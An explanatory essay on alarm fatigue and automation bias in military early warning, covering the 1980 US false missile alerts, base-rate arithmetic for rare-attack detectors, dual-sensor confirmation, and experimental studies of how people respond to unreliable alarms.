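# Alarm fatigue and automated decision support in military command

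## How military warnings and decision aids reach a commander

Alarm fatigue and automation bias are two ways people misuse machines that warn or advise them. Alarm fatigue is a slower, weaker or absent response to alarms, caused by exposure to many alarms that needed no action. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output, or its lack of output, instead of checking the available evidence. Both matter in military command because commanders rarely observe an attack directly. They depend on early warning systems, made up of sensors, computers and command posts, to detect a missile launch and report it before impact. They also use decision-support systems, software that ranks, filters or recommends options for a person to accept or reject.

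The American missile warning system of 1980 is a convenient model because investigators described it in unusual detail after two false alarms that June. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divided the system into three parts: sensors that detect a launch, computers and communication links that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean. The satellites and computers have changed since then, but several of the radars are still in service.

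### From the sensor to the display

If the Soviet Union launched a missile from a silo, a warning satellite would pick up the infrared radiation from its burning motor shortly after launch, and the system would compare this radiation with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Some minutes later, a ground radar would detect the missile itself. Radars in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at sites in Greenland, Alaska and England, would be the first to detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) from Soviet territory. Pave Paws, a pair of newer radars on the east and west coasts of the United States, would be the first to detect missiles from submarines off those coasts.

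Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an account of the system by a serving Air Force officer, lists what the Pave Paws radar reported: the type of object, the time of launch, and the predicted time and place of impact. The radar's operator added how confident he or she was in the report, so human judgement entered the chain at the sensor site, well before the data reached a general.

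The data then went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command whose post lies inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the computers there. The communications segment received, formatted and routed messages, with one machine processing live data while a second stood by as a backup. The auditors considered this segment the most critical because every message passed through it. Another segment processed the warning data and displayed the results. NORAD then sent out warning messages with its own assessment of how far to trust them.

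Three other command posts received those messages. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center, in the Pentagon, supported the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. An alternate centre at Fort Ritchie, Maryland, stood by in case the Pentagon was lost.

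The satellites and the Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis of a submarine attack, so an officer in Nebraska could compare two displays of the same event, one from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers. All the other radars reported only to NORAD, and the other posts received only the processed results.

In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained that data reached NORAD's own screens by a different route from the data sent to other command posts. NORAD's staff had no display of what their computers were sending out. A fault on the outgoing line could therefore make false missiles appear on Strategic Air Command's screens in Nebraska while NORAD's screens in Colorado showed none, as happened in June 1980.

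### Duty officers and the three conferences

The officers on duty deal with a warning first, and the President hears of it only if they and their superiors pass it up. In 1980 they did this through telephone conferences at three levels.

The lowest level was the missile display conference, which joined the duty officers of the command posts. The command director at NORAD contacted the sensor sites to find out whether a detection was valid, while the Pentagon centre opened the line to the other posts. The director then told everyone on the line whether the launch threatened North America. These conferences were routine, and officers held thousands of them in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Foreign test launches, changes in the position of the sensors, and natural events that resembled launches all set them off. A conference ended when the commander of NORAD judged that the available data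 showed either a threat or no threat.

If the commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Their job was to determine the nature of the threat and order first steps to help American forces survive it, such as launching an airborne command post. SAC acted even earlier. Brown told Carter that SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because a bomber on the ground has only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice, arguing that starting engines commits nobody to an attack and that many further steps, under senior civilian and military control, must come before a bombing mission.

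The highest level was the missile attack conference, which brought in all senior personnel, including the President. When Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, no one had ever convened one except as an exercise. The National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has reconstructed an exercise of 6 October 1977 in which President Carter took part. David Aaron, then deputy national security adviser, recalled that more than twenty people were on the line, most of whom Carter had never met, and that Carter asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. In such exercises, an officer at the Pentagon was to talk the participants through a "Decision Handbook" of responses drawn from the SIOP, the American nuclear war plan.

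The senators recommended that NORAD continue to judge whether an attack was under way while other people decided how to respond. Everyone they asked agreed that the two tasks should be separate, since both would fall in the same few minutes of extreme pressure and require different kinds of thought. The senators admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question.

### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

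Dual phenomenology is the rule that "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared satellites, must confirm an attack (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer* on nuclear command, 2025). Hart and Goldwater called the rule a fundamental design feature of the warning system, and the United States still uses it.

The rule helps because the two sensor types tend to make different mistakes. Natural phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a missile's infrared signature, but they do not usually return a radar echo like that of a warhead. A spent rocket body falling out of orbit can mislead a radar, but it has no burning motor for the satellite to detect. If each sensor type produced a false detection in one hour out of every thousand, and the two erred independently, both would err in the same hour only once in a million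 hours.

That calculation is valid only if the sensors err independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that produces errors in several channels meant to check each other. Two sensors that share a computer or a communication line are vulnerable to such a failure even if they work on different physical principles. The rule does not protect against false data that arise downstream of the sensors unless someone checks the sensors again. The duty officers made this check in June 1980 and found that the direct sensor displays showed no missiles, although the processed display did.

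The rule was not absolute either. According to *Defensive Watch*, the normal practice was to take no significant action until a second source had verified the satellite's detection, "except in cases of early, substantial single-source evidence". The article does not define "substantial". Officers also applied the idea of a second source more loosely than the definition suggests. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, about a night when one radar reported a submarine missile with high confidence. Procedure called for a higher-level conference, but the duty officer held back, partly because no second radar had confirmed the track. His doubt was justified, but a second radar would have been a weaker check than a satellite, because two radars work on the same principle and the same object can mislead both.

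### Why only minutes remain

There is little time to confirm a warning of missile attack. Long-range missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines closer to its shores in perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on the command of nuclear forces. Some sensors also detect an attack later than others. In the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the historian William Burr puts the warning time at 25 to 30 minutes for the infrared satellites but only about 15 for the northern radars. Waiting for those radars to confirm an ICBM attack would therefore use up about half of the missiles' flight time.

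Officers must then assess the data and convene a conference, the President must choose, and the order must reach the crews who carry it out. Analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that this leaves the President less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's staff and later became Secretary of Defense, put the time at three to seven minutes. These are estimates for a case that has never occurred, and a submarine attack at close range may leave even less time than the lower estimate.

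The deadline comes from a plan called launch under attack, in which a country fires its missiles after warning of an attack but before the incoming warheads destroy them. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once warheads have exploded. American planners doubted they could rely on this because silos, bomber bases and command posts were all vulnerable. Submarine missiles might also destroy much of the warning system before the first ICBM arrived. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), Cold War doctrine held that deterrence required the ability to retaliate even against a massive attack. By the late 1970s, launch under attack had become an established option in the war plans. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued that this weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already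 occurred.

Critics of the option to launch on warning also argue that time pressure could lead to an accidental launch. Its defenders reply that no rule requires a president to use the option, and that American forces can withstand a first strike and still retaliate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* attributes this position to the Biden administration's 2022 policy. If that is right, the ten-minute limit comes less from physics than from wanting to keep the land-based missiles usable, and a president willing to lose them could wait. But because the option exists, the whole warning chain has to work fast enough for a president to use it.

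### Alarms and decision aids

An alarm signals that something is happening, while a decision aid suggests what it is and what to do about it. One machine can do both. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 instruction of the US Strategic Command, which now commands American nuclear forces. It divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch against noise such as aurora or solar glare, and its output is an alarm. Discrimination means analysing the launch to separate missiles that threaten American interests from those that do not. The result of discrimination is already advice, though it reaches the officer on the same screen as the alarm. Notification means sending both results to the command centres.

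Alarms and decision aids fail differently. An alarm fails by sounding for nothing or by staying silent, whereas a decision aid can be wrong about a real event. *Operational Risk Management in Integrated Air Defense Systems and Operational Cyber*, a U.S. Air Force Academy course text, breaks an air defence engagement into eight steps: detect, identify, track, combine data from several sensors, decide, assign a weapon, guide it, and assess the outcome. If a radar correctly detects an airliner but software then labels it hostile, the alarm was right and the advice was wrong. A crew that checks only whether an aircraft is really there will miss the error.

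The decision-support systems that armed forces use in 2026 fall mostly in the middle of that sequence. Some merge reports from many sensors into one picture, as the American warning system does with its satellites, radars and detectors of nuclear explosions. Air-defence software identifies tracks, ranks them by threat and proposes a weapon for each, and newer AI systems propose targets for attack. Nuclear commanders have been more cautious about AI. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop". The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* reports that Chinese specialists are optimistic that AI could tell real alarms from false ones, but this does not show that such a system is in service.

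### Four outcomes and two human failures

At any moment an attack is either under way or not, and the system either warns or stays silent. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Attack under way | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| **System warns** | Hit | False alarm |
| **System stays silent** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Engineers can adjust the threshold, which is the strength of evidence at which the system sounds an alarm. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. Hart and Goldwater described this balance as a continuing problem because the detection system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections. According to the 2011 instruction, the rate of mistaken reports is adjustable, but the possibility of them "can never be eliminated".

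The right threshold depends on the harm each kind of error would cause. For short-range missiles in a regional war, Hayes notes, commanders have adopted what they call "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. Troops lose a little time if they take cover unnecessarily, but they may die if they get no warning. A false report of an attack on the United States itself could contribute to a nuclear launch, so the same instruction requires warning of such an attack to be unambiguous as well as timely, though these requirements conflict.

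The table describes only the machine. The person responding can still ignore a true warning or act on a false one. Alarm fatigue makes the first error more likely. Automation bias can lead to the second, and it can also turn a miss into a disaster when people take a silent screen as proof that nothing is wrong. In June 1980, Brown addressed both errors. He told Carter that he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored", and he was confident that the United States would take no offensive action on false information. Both errors are hard to prevent by training alone, because an officer who has learned from repeated false alarms to doubt the display will also doubt it during a real attack.

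## Why most alarms of a rare attack are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still give mostly false alarms if the event it warns of is rare enough. Signal detection theory describes how a detector, human or machine, separates a real event from background noise, and where to set its threshold. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is true. Both apply to medical tests and car alarms as much as to missile warning. Much of the best data comes from those fields, because there is no record of nuclear missile attacks to measure a detector against.

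### Signal, noise and the threshold

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists later applied it to human judgement. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) applies it to any yes-or-no question that someone must answer from ambiguous evidence, such as whether a patient has cancer or whether an aircraft intends to attack a ship.

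The theory places the evidence on a single scale. For a warning satellite, the scale might be how closely an infrared reading matches the signature of a known missile. Readings would mostly be high during an attack (the signal) and low at other times (the noise), but both sets of readings vary enough to overlap. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with pressure in the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either.

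Sensitivity is the detector's ability to tell signal from noise. It is higher when the two distributions overlap less. A common index is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Swets and colleagues prefer A, the share of pairs in which the detector picks out the real case when shown one real case and one harmless one. A ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection.

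Moving the threshold leaves sensitivity unchanged and only trades one kind of error for the other. In one of Swets and colleagues' examples, a radiologist who acts whenever the probability of breast cancer reaches 5% finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the radiologist acts at 2%, they find 95 of every 100 cancers but wrongly flag 50 of every 100 healthy women.

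Only better evidence can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. Swets and colleagues describe a study in which six general radiologists read mammograms unaided, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. Their accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve (A), rose from 0.81 to 0.87. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, this meant finding 80% of the cancers instead of 67%. They could instead have kept finding 67% and cut the false-alarm rate to 8%.

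### How a feared miss lowers the threshold

Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) with a formula for the best threshold. It states the threshold as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is an attack divided by its probability if there is none. The alarm should sound when the ratio exceeds:

**[P(no attack) ÷ P(attack)] × [(benefit of correct silence + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit of a hit + cost of a miss)]**

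The probabilities in the formula are base rates, so the threshold is higher for rarer events. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 270 years. If the benefits of correct decisions and the harms of wrong ones were all equal, the alarm should sound only on evidence at least about 100,000 times as likely during an attack as without one.

Fear of a miss lowers the alarm threshold. If being right during an attack matters 1,000 times as much as being right on a quiet day, the threshold falls from 100,000 to 100. Evidence that barely reaches this threshold leaves the chance of an attack at about 1 in 1,000. The system should still sound the alarm, because a miss would be so much worse than a wasted response. Almost all of its weakest alarms will therefore be false, even though its designers have made no mistake.

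How far the threshold should fall depends on what people do when the alarm sounds. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker with several possible actions can set a separate threshold for each. The American conferences worked in roughly this way. The threshold for a telephone call between duty officers can be very low, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of their time. Launching missiles on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, and anyone who considers that as bad as failing to respond to a real attack should demand evidence of at least 100,000 to 1 in peacetime before launching.

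Eliminating a detector's last few misses can greatly increase its false alarms. A hypothetical detector catches 99.9% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If its readings on days with and without an attack follow bell curves of equal width, the averages are 6.8 standard deviations apart, so the curves hardly overlap. If a government lowers the threshold to catch 99.99% of attacks, false alarms become ten times as frequent, about one every three years. At the peacetime attack rate, the original threshold is best for someone who considers a miss about 12,000 times as bad as a false alarm, while the lower one is best only for someone who considers it about 850,000 times as bad.

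Defense planners who wait for more evidence can be more certain, but they leave less time to respond. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) presents a model for intelligence analysts that revises the probability of an attack as reports arrive. The analyst must then decide when to warn by weighing a false alert against a missed one, given how much notice the response plans need. If a plan needs more notice, the analyst has to warn earlier, on weaker evidence.

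Designers often balance false alarms against misses without considering how rare the event is, and a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley concluded that this omission often causes false alarms. The formula also finds the best threshold only for a detector that acts alone. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* cites a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which found that a person and an alarm working together may do better than the person alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. People may ignore an alarm that sounds too often, so the best threshold for the pair can be higher than for the machine alone.

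### From an alarm to the chance of an attack

The detector's 99.9% is the probability of an alarm given an attack. A commander needs the reverse, the probability of an attack given an alarm. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

**P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)**

P(alarm) includes both true and false alarms. For example, over 10 million days at the peacetime rate of 1 in 100,000, there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would catch practically all of them. On the other 9,999,900 days, it would give about 1,000 false alarms. About 100 of the 1,100 alarms would be true, so the chance that any one alarm is true is about 9%.

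Many people would answer 99.9%, because they confuse the two probabilities. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect or the base-rate fallacy. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) warns of it in the search for extraterrestrial signals. Its example has the same base rate, with 10 artificial signals among a million, and an algorithm that recognises 99.9% of the artificial ones. If that algorithm also mistook one natural signal in 1,000 for an artificial one, it would report about 1,000 natural signals along with the 10 artificial ones.

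An alarm is much more likely to be true in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. Suppose the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per day. Over 10 million such days there would be 10,000 attacks and still only about 1,000 false alarms, so about 91% of alarms would be true, even though the detector is no better than before. An officer is therefore right to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis.

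But the officer has to estimate the crisis rate, and the detector provides no check on that estimate. If leaders believe the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when it is only 9% likely. A crisis could also bring more missile tests and exercises for the sensors to pick up. If false alarms became ten times as frequent, the 91% would fall to 50%, even if the daily chance really were 1 in 1,000.

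There is also no long record of attacks from which to calculate the base rate. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies Bayes' rule to the American warning system and defines probability as a degree of belief. According to its abstract, the figures "may be fuzzy" because there is so little evidence. The abstract also raises the question of how much weight such uncertain probabilities should carry when a mistake could mean an accidental nuclear attack. The worked example shows how strongly the answer depends on the base rate, but its percentages do not describe any real system.

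The same problem affects any detector of rare events. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined devices that warn a driver of an imminent crash. Engineers had already built systems with high detection rates and low false-alarm rates, but the paper showed mathematically that only a small proportion of alarms would precede a real collision, because collisions are so rare in ordinary driving. A driver can at least check an alarm by looking at the road. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same argument about software that detects intruders on a computer network. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

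### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor can make up for a low base rate. If two copies of the invented detector make independent errors, the chance that both sound on a day without an attack is 1 in 10,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100 million. On a day with an attack, both sound 99.8% of the time. At the peacetime rate, a double alarm is therefore true about 99.9% of the time, compared with 9% for a single alarm. But acting only on double alarms doubles the misses, from 1 attack in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, because a failure of either sensor now blocks a true warning.

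This is the arithmetic behind dual phenomenology, but even a rare common-cause failure changes the result sharply. Suppose that 1 false alarm in 100 comes from a fault that affects both sensors, and the rest are independent. The chance of a false double alarm rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in a million, and the share of double alarms that are true falls to about 91%.

| Chance of attack per day | One sensor | Two independent sensors | Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared |
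|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 (peacetime) | 9% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 91% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

*Chance that an alarm is true when every sensor sounds (invented figures)*

A third sensor with the same fault would barely help, because the fault would set off all three and the chance of a false triple alarm would remain about 1 in a million. A less accurate sensor without the fault could add more protection than another accurate one with it. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, made a similar point about nuclear command in 1987. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018), he considered it very unlikely that redundant sensors would report falsely on the same day unless they shared a way of failing.

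The calculation also assumes that an officer can tell which reports are independent. Swets and colleagues warn that counting the same information twice doubles its effect on the final probability. Two screens that show the output of one computer should count as one confirmation, even though they look like two.

### The conference counts of 1979 and 1980

The real American system produced far more alerts than the hypothetical detector. Hart and Goldwater published the number of conferences officers held between January 1979 and June 1980.

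| | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Officers held about seven display conferences a day over the 18 months. About one every four days concerned a possible threat to North America. They held a threat assessment conference about once every four and a half months.

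The number of routine conferences also rose quickly, from about four a day in 1979 to nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives three reasons for the increase. The United States had brought more sensitive sensors into service, which operators had to keep testing and calibrating. The Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. None of these means that the equipment had become less reliable. More sensitive sensors would be an improvement, even though they gave officers more to sort through.

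In many of the 3,850 display conferences, the system had correctly detected a launch that threatened nobody, so not all of them were false alarms. Marsh criticised two earlier modellers, Sennott and Crissey, for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. That definition gives 147 false alarms in 18 months, whereas Marsh counted six at NORAD in the three years from 1978 to 1980. Marsh's figure is closer to what the public would mean by a false alarm of nuclear attack. The larger numbers are more useful for studying the workload of duty officers, because someone had to assess each event.

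The threat assessment conferences also had a mixture of causes. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered a rocket body falling out of orbit as a missile launch. In November, simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computer system by mistake. The March 1980 conference followed the real launch of four Soviet submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the predicted "fan" of one missile, the area it might reach, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors correctly detected the launches, but the predicted path of one missile was wrong. A faulty computer chip caused the fourth conference, on 3 June 1980.

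Even the short list of four omits a serious false alarm. The same fault returned on 6 June, and some bomber crews again started their engines. This alarm is not among the four because officers resolved it without a threat assessment conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

In these counts, successive thresholds filter out harmless events. If the true chance of an attack were the invented 1 in 100,000 per day, and conferences continued at the pace of 1979 and 1980, officers would hold about 700,000 display conferences for every real attack. About 27,000 of those would concern possible threats, and about 730 threat assessment conferences would follow. An alarm is more likely to be real at each step, but even at the third, nearly all would be false. These figures are rough, especially the 730, which is based on only four events.

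Nearly all the activity at the lowest level came from sensors picking up harmless objects, but two of the four threat assessment conferences began with false data inside NORAD's own computers and communications. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that its equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year. Such data can be harder to filter than a stray infrared reading because they can look like a complete attack, with missile numbers already filled in. Estimating the risk of a common-cause failure would require knowing how often these faults occurred and how many displays each one affected, but NORAD kept no record of them before June 1980.

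## What alarm fatigue is and when it occurs

The American duty officers of 1980 dealt with harmless alarms every day. They would have had alarm fatigue only if those alarms had made them respond less carefully to later ones. An officer who ignores an alarm because he is asleep, or because he has checked the sensor data and found nothing, does not have alarm fatigue.

The term comes from hospitals, where bedside monitors sound whenever a patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level leaves a set range. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses defines it as sensory overload from excessive alarms, which dulls clinicians to the sound and makes them more likely to miss an alarm, according to *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* (2026), a study of intensive-care nurses. The study cites estimates that 85% to 99% of alarms are false or clinically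 insignificant, and that staff may encounter up to 1,000 per shift. Findings from hospitals may not carry over to a command post, because at the pace of early 1980 the American duty officers would have needed almost three months to hold 1,000 conferences.

Medical researchers do not agree on what "alarm fatigue" means. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025) tried to produce a single definition, but this was difficult because many publications described the condition loosely or did not define it. Most descriptions mentioned an excessive number of alarms and a weaker response to them. Some added emotional strain or scepticism towards the equipment.

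One nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been on the ward for days, "I would just press the button to silence it." Another recalled a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time. Staff resuscitated the patient, who recovered less well than they had hoped.

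The cry-wolf effect is an older and narrower idea than alarm fatigue, usually credited to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz and his 1984 book on the psychology of false alarms. After repeated false alarms, people stop believing the system and respond slowly or not at all. Alarm fatigue also covers true alarms that needed no action. For example, an officer who handles ten reports of real test launches a day might become careless about the eleventh.

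### Other reasons for a weak response

Sensory habituation is a fading response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence, whatever the stimulus means, as when people stop noticing a ticking clock. If habituation is why someone ignores an alarm, a new alarm sound should restore the response, but it would do little for someone who no longer believes the alarm.

Detection also declines over a long watch, even without false alarms. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock face for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. A break helps with this decline, but an officer will still remember last month's false alarms after a night's sleep.

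Too many alarms at once can overload an operator, even one who is new to the job. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, which made it hard for the operators to pick out the important ones.

Alarm fatigue is hard to tell apart from reasonable discounting, because both come from experience of needless alarms. Someone who learns that nine alarms in ten are false has good grounds for doubting the next one. One way to separate the two is to change how likely alarms are to be true and see whether the person's response changes too. An alarm is much more likely to be true in a crisis, so an officer who was only discounting would respond much more readily once he knew a crisis had begun, while a fatigued officer would be slower to change.

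### Alarms that people cannot check

Psychologists have mostly studied the cry-wolf effect by giving students a demanding task and interrupting it with alarms of known reliability. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) did this with 138 undergraduates, using alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to either all of the alarms or none.

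Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time. If a miss is more than three times as harmful as a needless response, it is best to respond to every alarm. No ratio between the two harms makes it better to respond to only some of them.

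All-or-none responses were much more common in a later experiment. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while a red light warned of faulty containers. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the warnings were true. The researchers told each student the real figures after a practice session. Students lost the same number of points for missing a faulty container as for responding needlessly to a good one.

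When at least 70% of the alarms were true, 16 of 21 students responded to nearly all of them. Of the other 35 students, whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all. On average, the group with the least reliable alarms responded to about 16% of them by the second half of the experiment.

The students who ignored nearly all the alarms had chosen a good strategy, because they could not have done better by guessing and they had more time for the arithmetic, where the groups with unreliable alarms did better. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety". The apparently extreme cry-wolf effect may therefore have been discounting by people who understood the rules of the experiment. In missile warning, a miss does far more harm than an unnecessary check, so the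 same reasoning would lead an officer to respond even to alarms that are very unlikely to be true.

People can also respond to an alarm but do so more slowly, and in nuclear warning even a short delay could matter. In a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues, summarised by Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but were clearly slower when only 25% were.

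### Alarms that people can check

Unlike those students, duty officers can usually look at other evidence, as they did in June 1980. Manzey and colleagues repeated their experiment with 80 new students who could open a display that always showed the true state of a container. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic.

When students could check their alarms, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Those whose alarms were true only 10% or 30% of the time checked nearly all of them, and none ignored 90% or more. They made the right decision on 98% and 95% of their alarms, respectively. Students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time did worse, at 82% and 87%, partly because they responded to many alarms without checking. But checking reduced the amount students completed in the other task. Those with unreliable alarms completed about 61 arithmetic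 orders on average, compared with 75 when checking was impossible.

The researchers then tried two ways of making the checks harder. In a third experiment, with 60 students, each check took about 14 seconds, which made little difference. In a fourth, another 60 students had an extra task to do at the same time, and the cry-wolf effect partly returned. Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time now ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. When 30% of alarms were true, checking was still the most common response. So a heavy workload undermined checking more than slow checks did. If the same holds in a command post, the danger is greatest in a crisis, when officers have more alarms and more other work.

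Air traffic control software gives a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together, and controllers can see both aircraft on the radar. The field study *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities to see whether controllers had responded. Of these, 47% were false. The facilities with more false alerts had no more late or missing responses to the true ones, and no more aircraft that actually came too close. The controllers had often acted before the alert sounded, so they did not depend on it to find the problem.

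This is good evidence that professionals can work with many false alarms without a cry-wolf effect. It is weaker evidence about missile warning, where far more than half of alarms are false and nobody can watch the launch sites directly. The comparison also covers only five facilities.

Other studies of air traffic control found higher rates of useless alerts but do not establish how controllers respond to them. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. They based this estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so we cannot use it to judge whether controllers were right to ignore the alerts. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts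 from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. That share is much closer to the one in missile warning, but two true alerts are too few to measure how controllers respond to true ones.

People's responses to alarms also do not always depend on the rate of false alarms. In the second experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), people watching road scenes ignored hazard warnings whether or not they were highly reliable. This conflicts with several earlier driving studies, but others also found that drivers complied about equally with more and less reliable warnings. Drivers, like controllers, can look for the hazard themselves, and some may give little weight to any warning, however reliable.

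### Compliance, reliance and the silent alarm

Operators also draw conclusions when an alarm does not sound. In papers published in 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, a researcher on human responses to warnings, distinguished compliance from reliance. Compliance is acting when the system gives an alarm, and reliance is refraining from acting or checking while the system is silent.

In theory, compliance should depend on the share of alarms that are true, and reliance on the share of silent periods with no threat. Most peacetime alarms from the hypothetical missile detector are false, but an attack is under way on only 1 in 100 million silent days, so an officer should doubt its alarms and still trust its silence almost completely. More false alarms should reduce only compliance, and more misses only reliance.

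Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students in four groups. The students used a joystick to track a moving target while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help, one had a perfect voice alert, and two had voice alerts that were right on 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alerts made only false alarms, and the other made only misses.

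| Alert | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

*The alert's record over 80 trials, and how well each group detected failures of the gauge*

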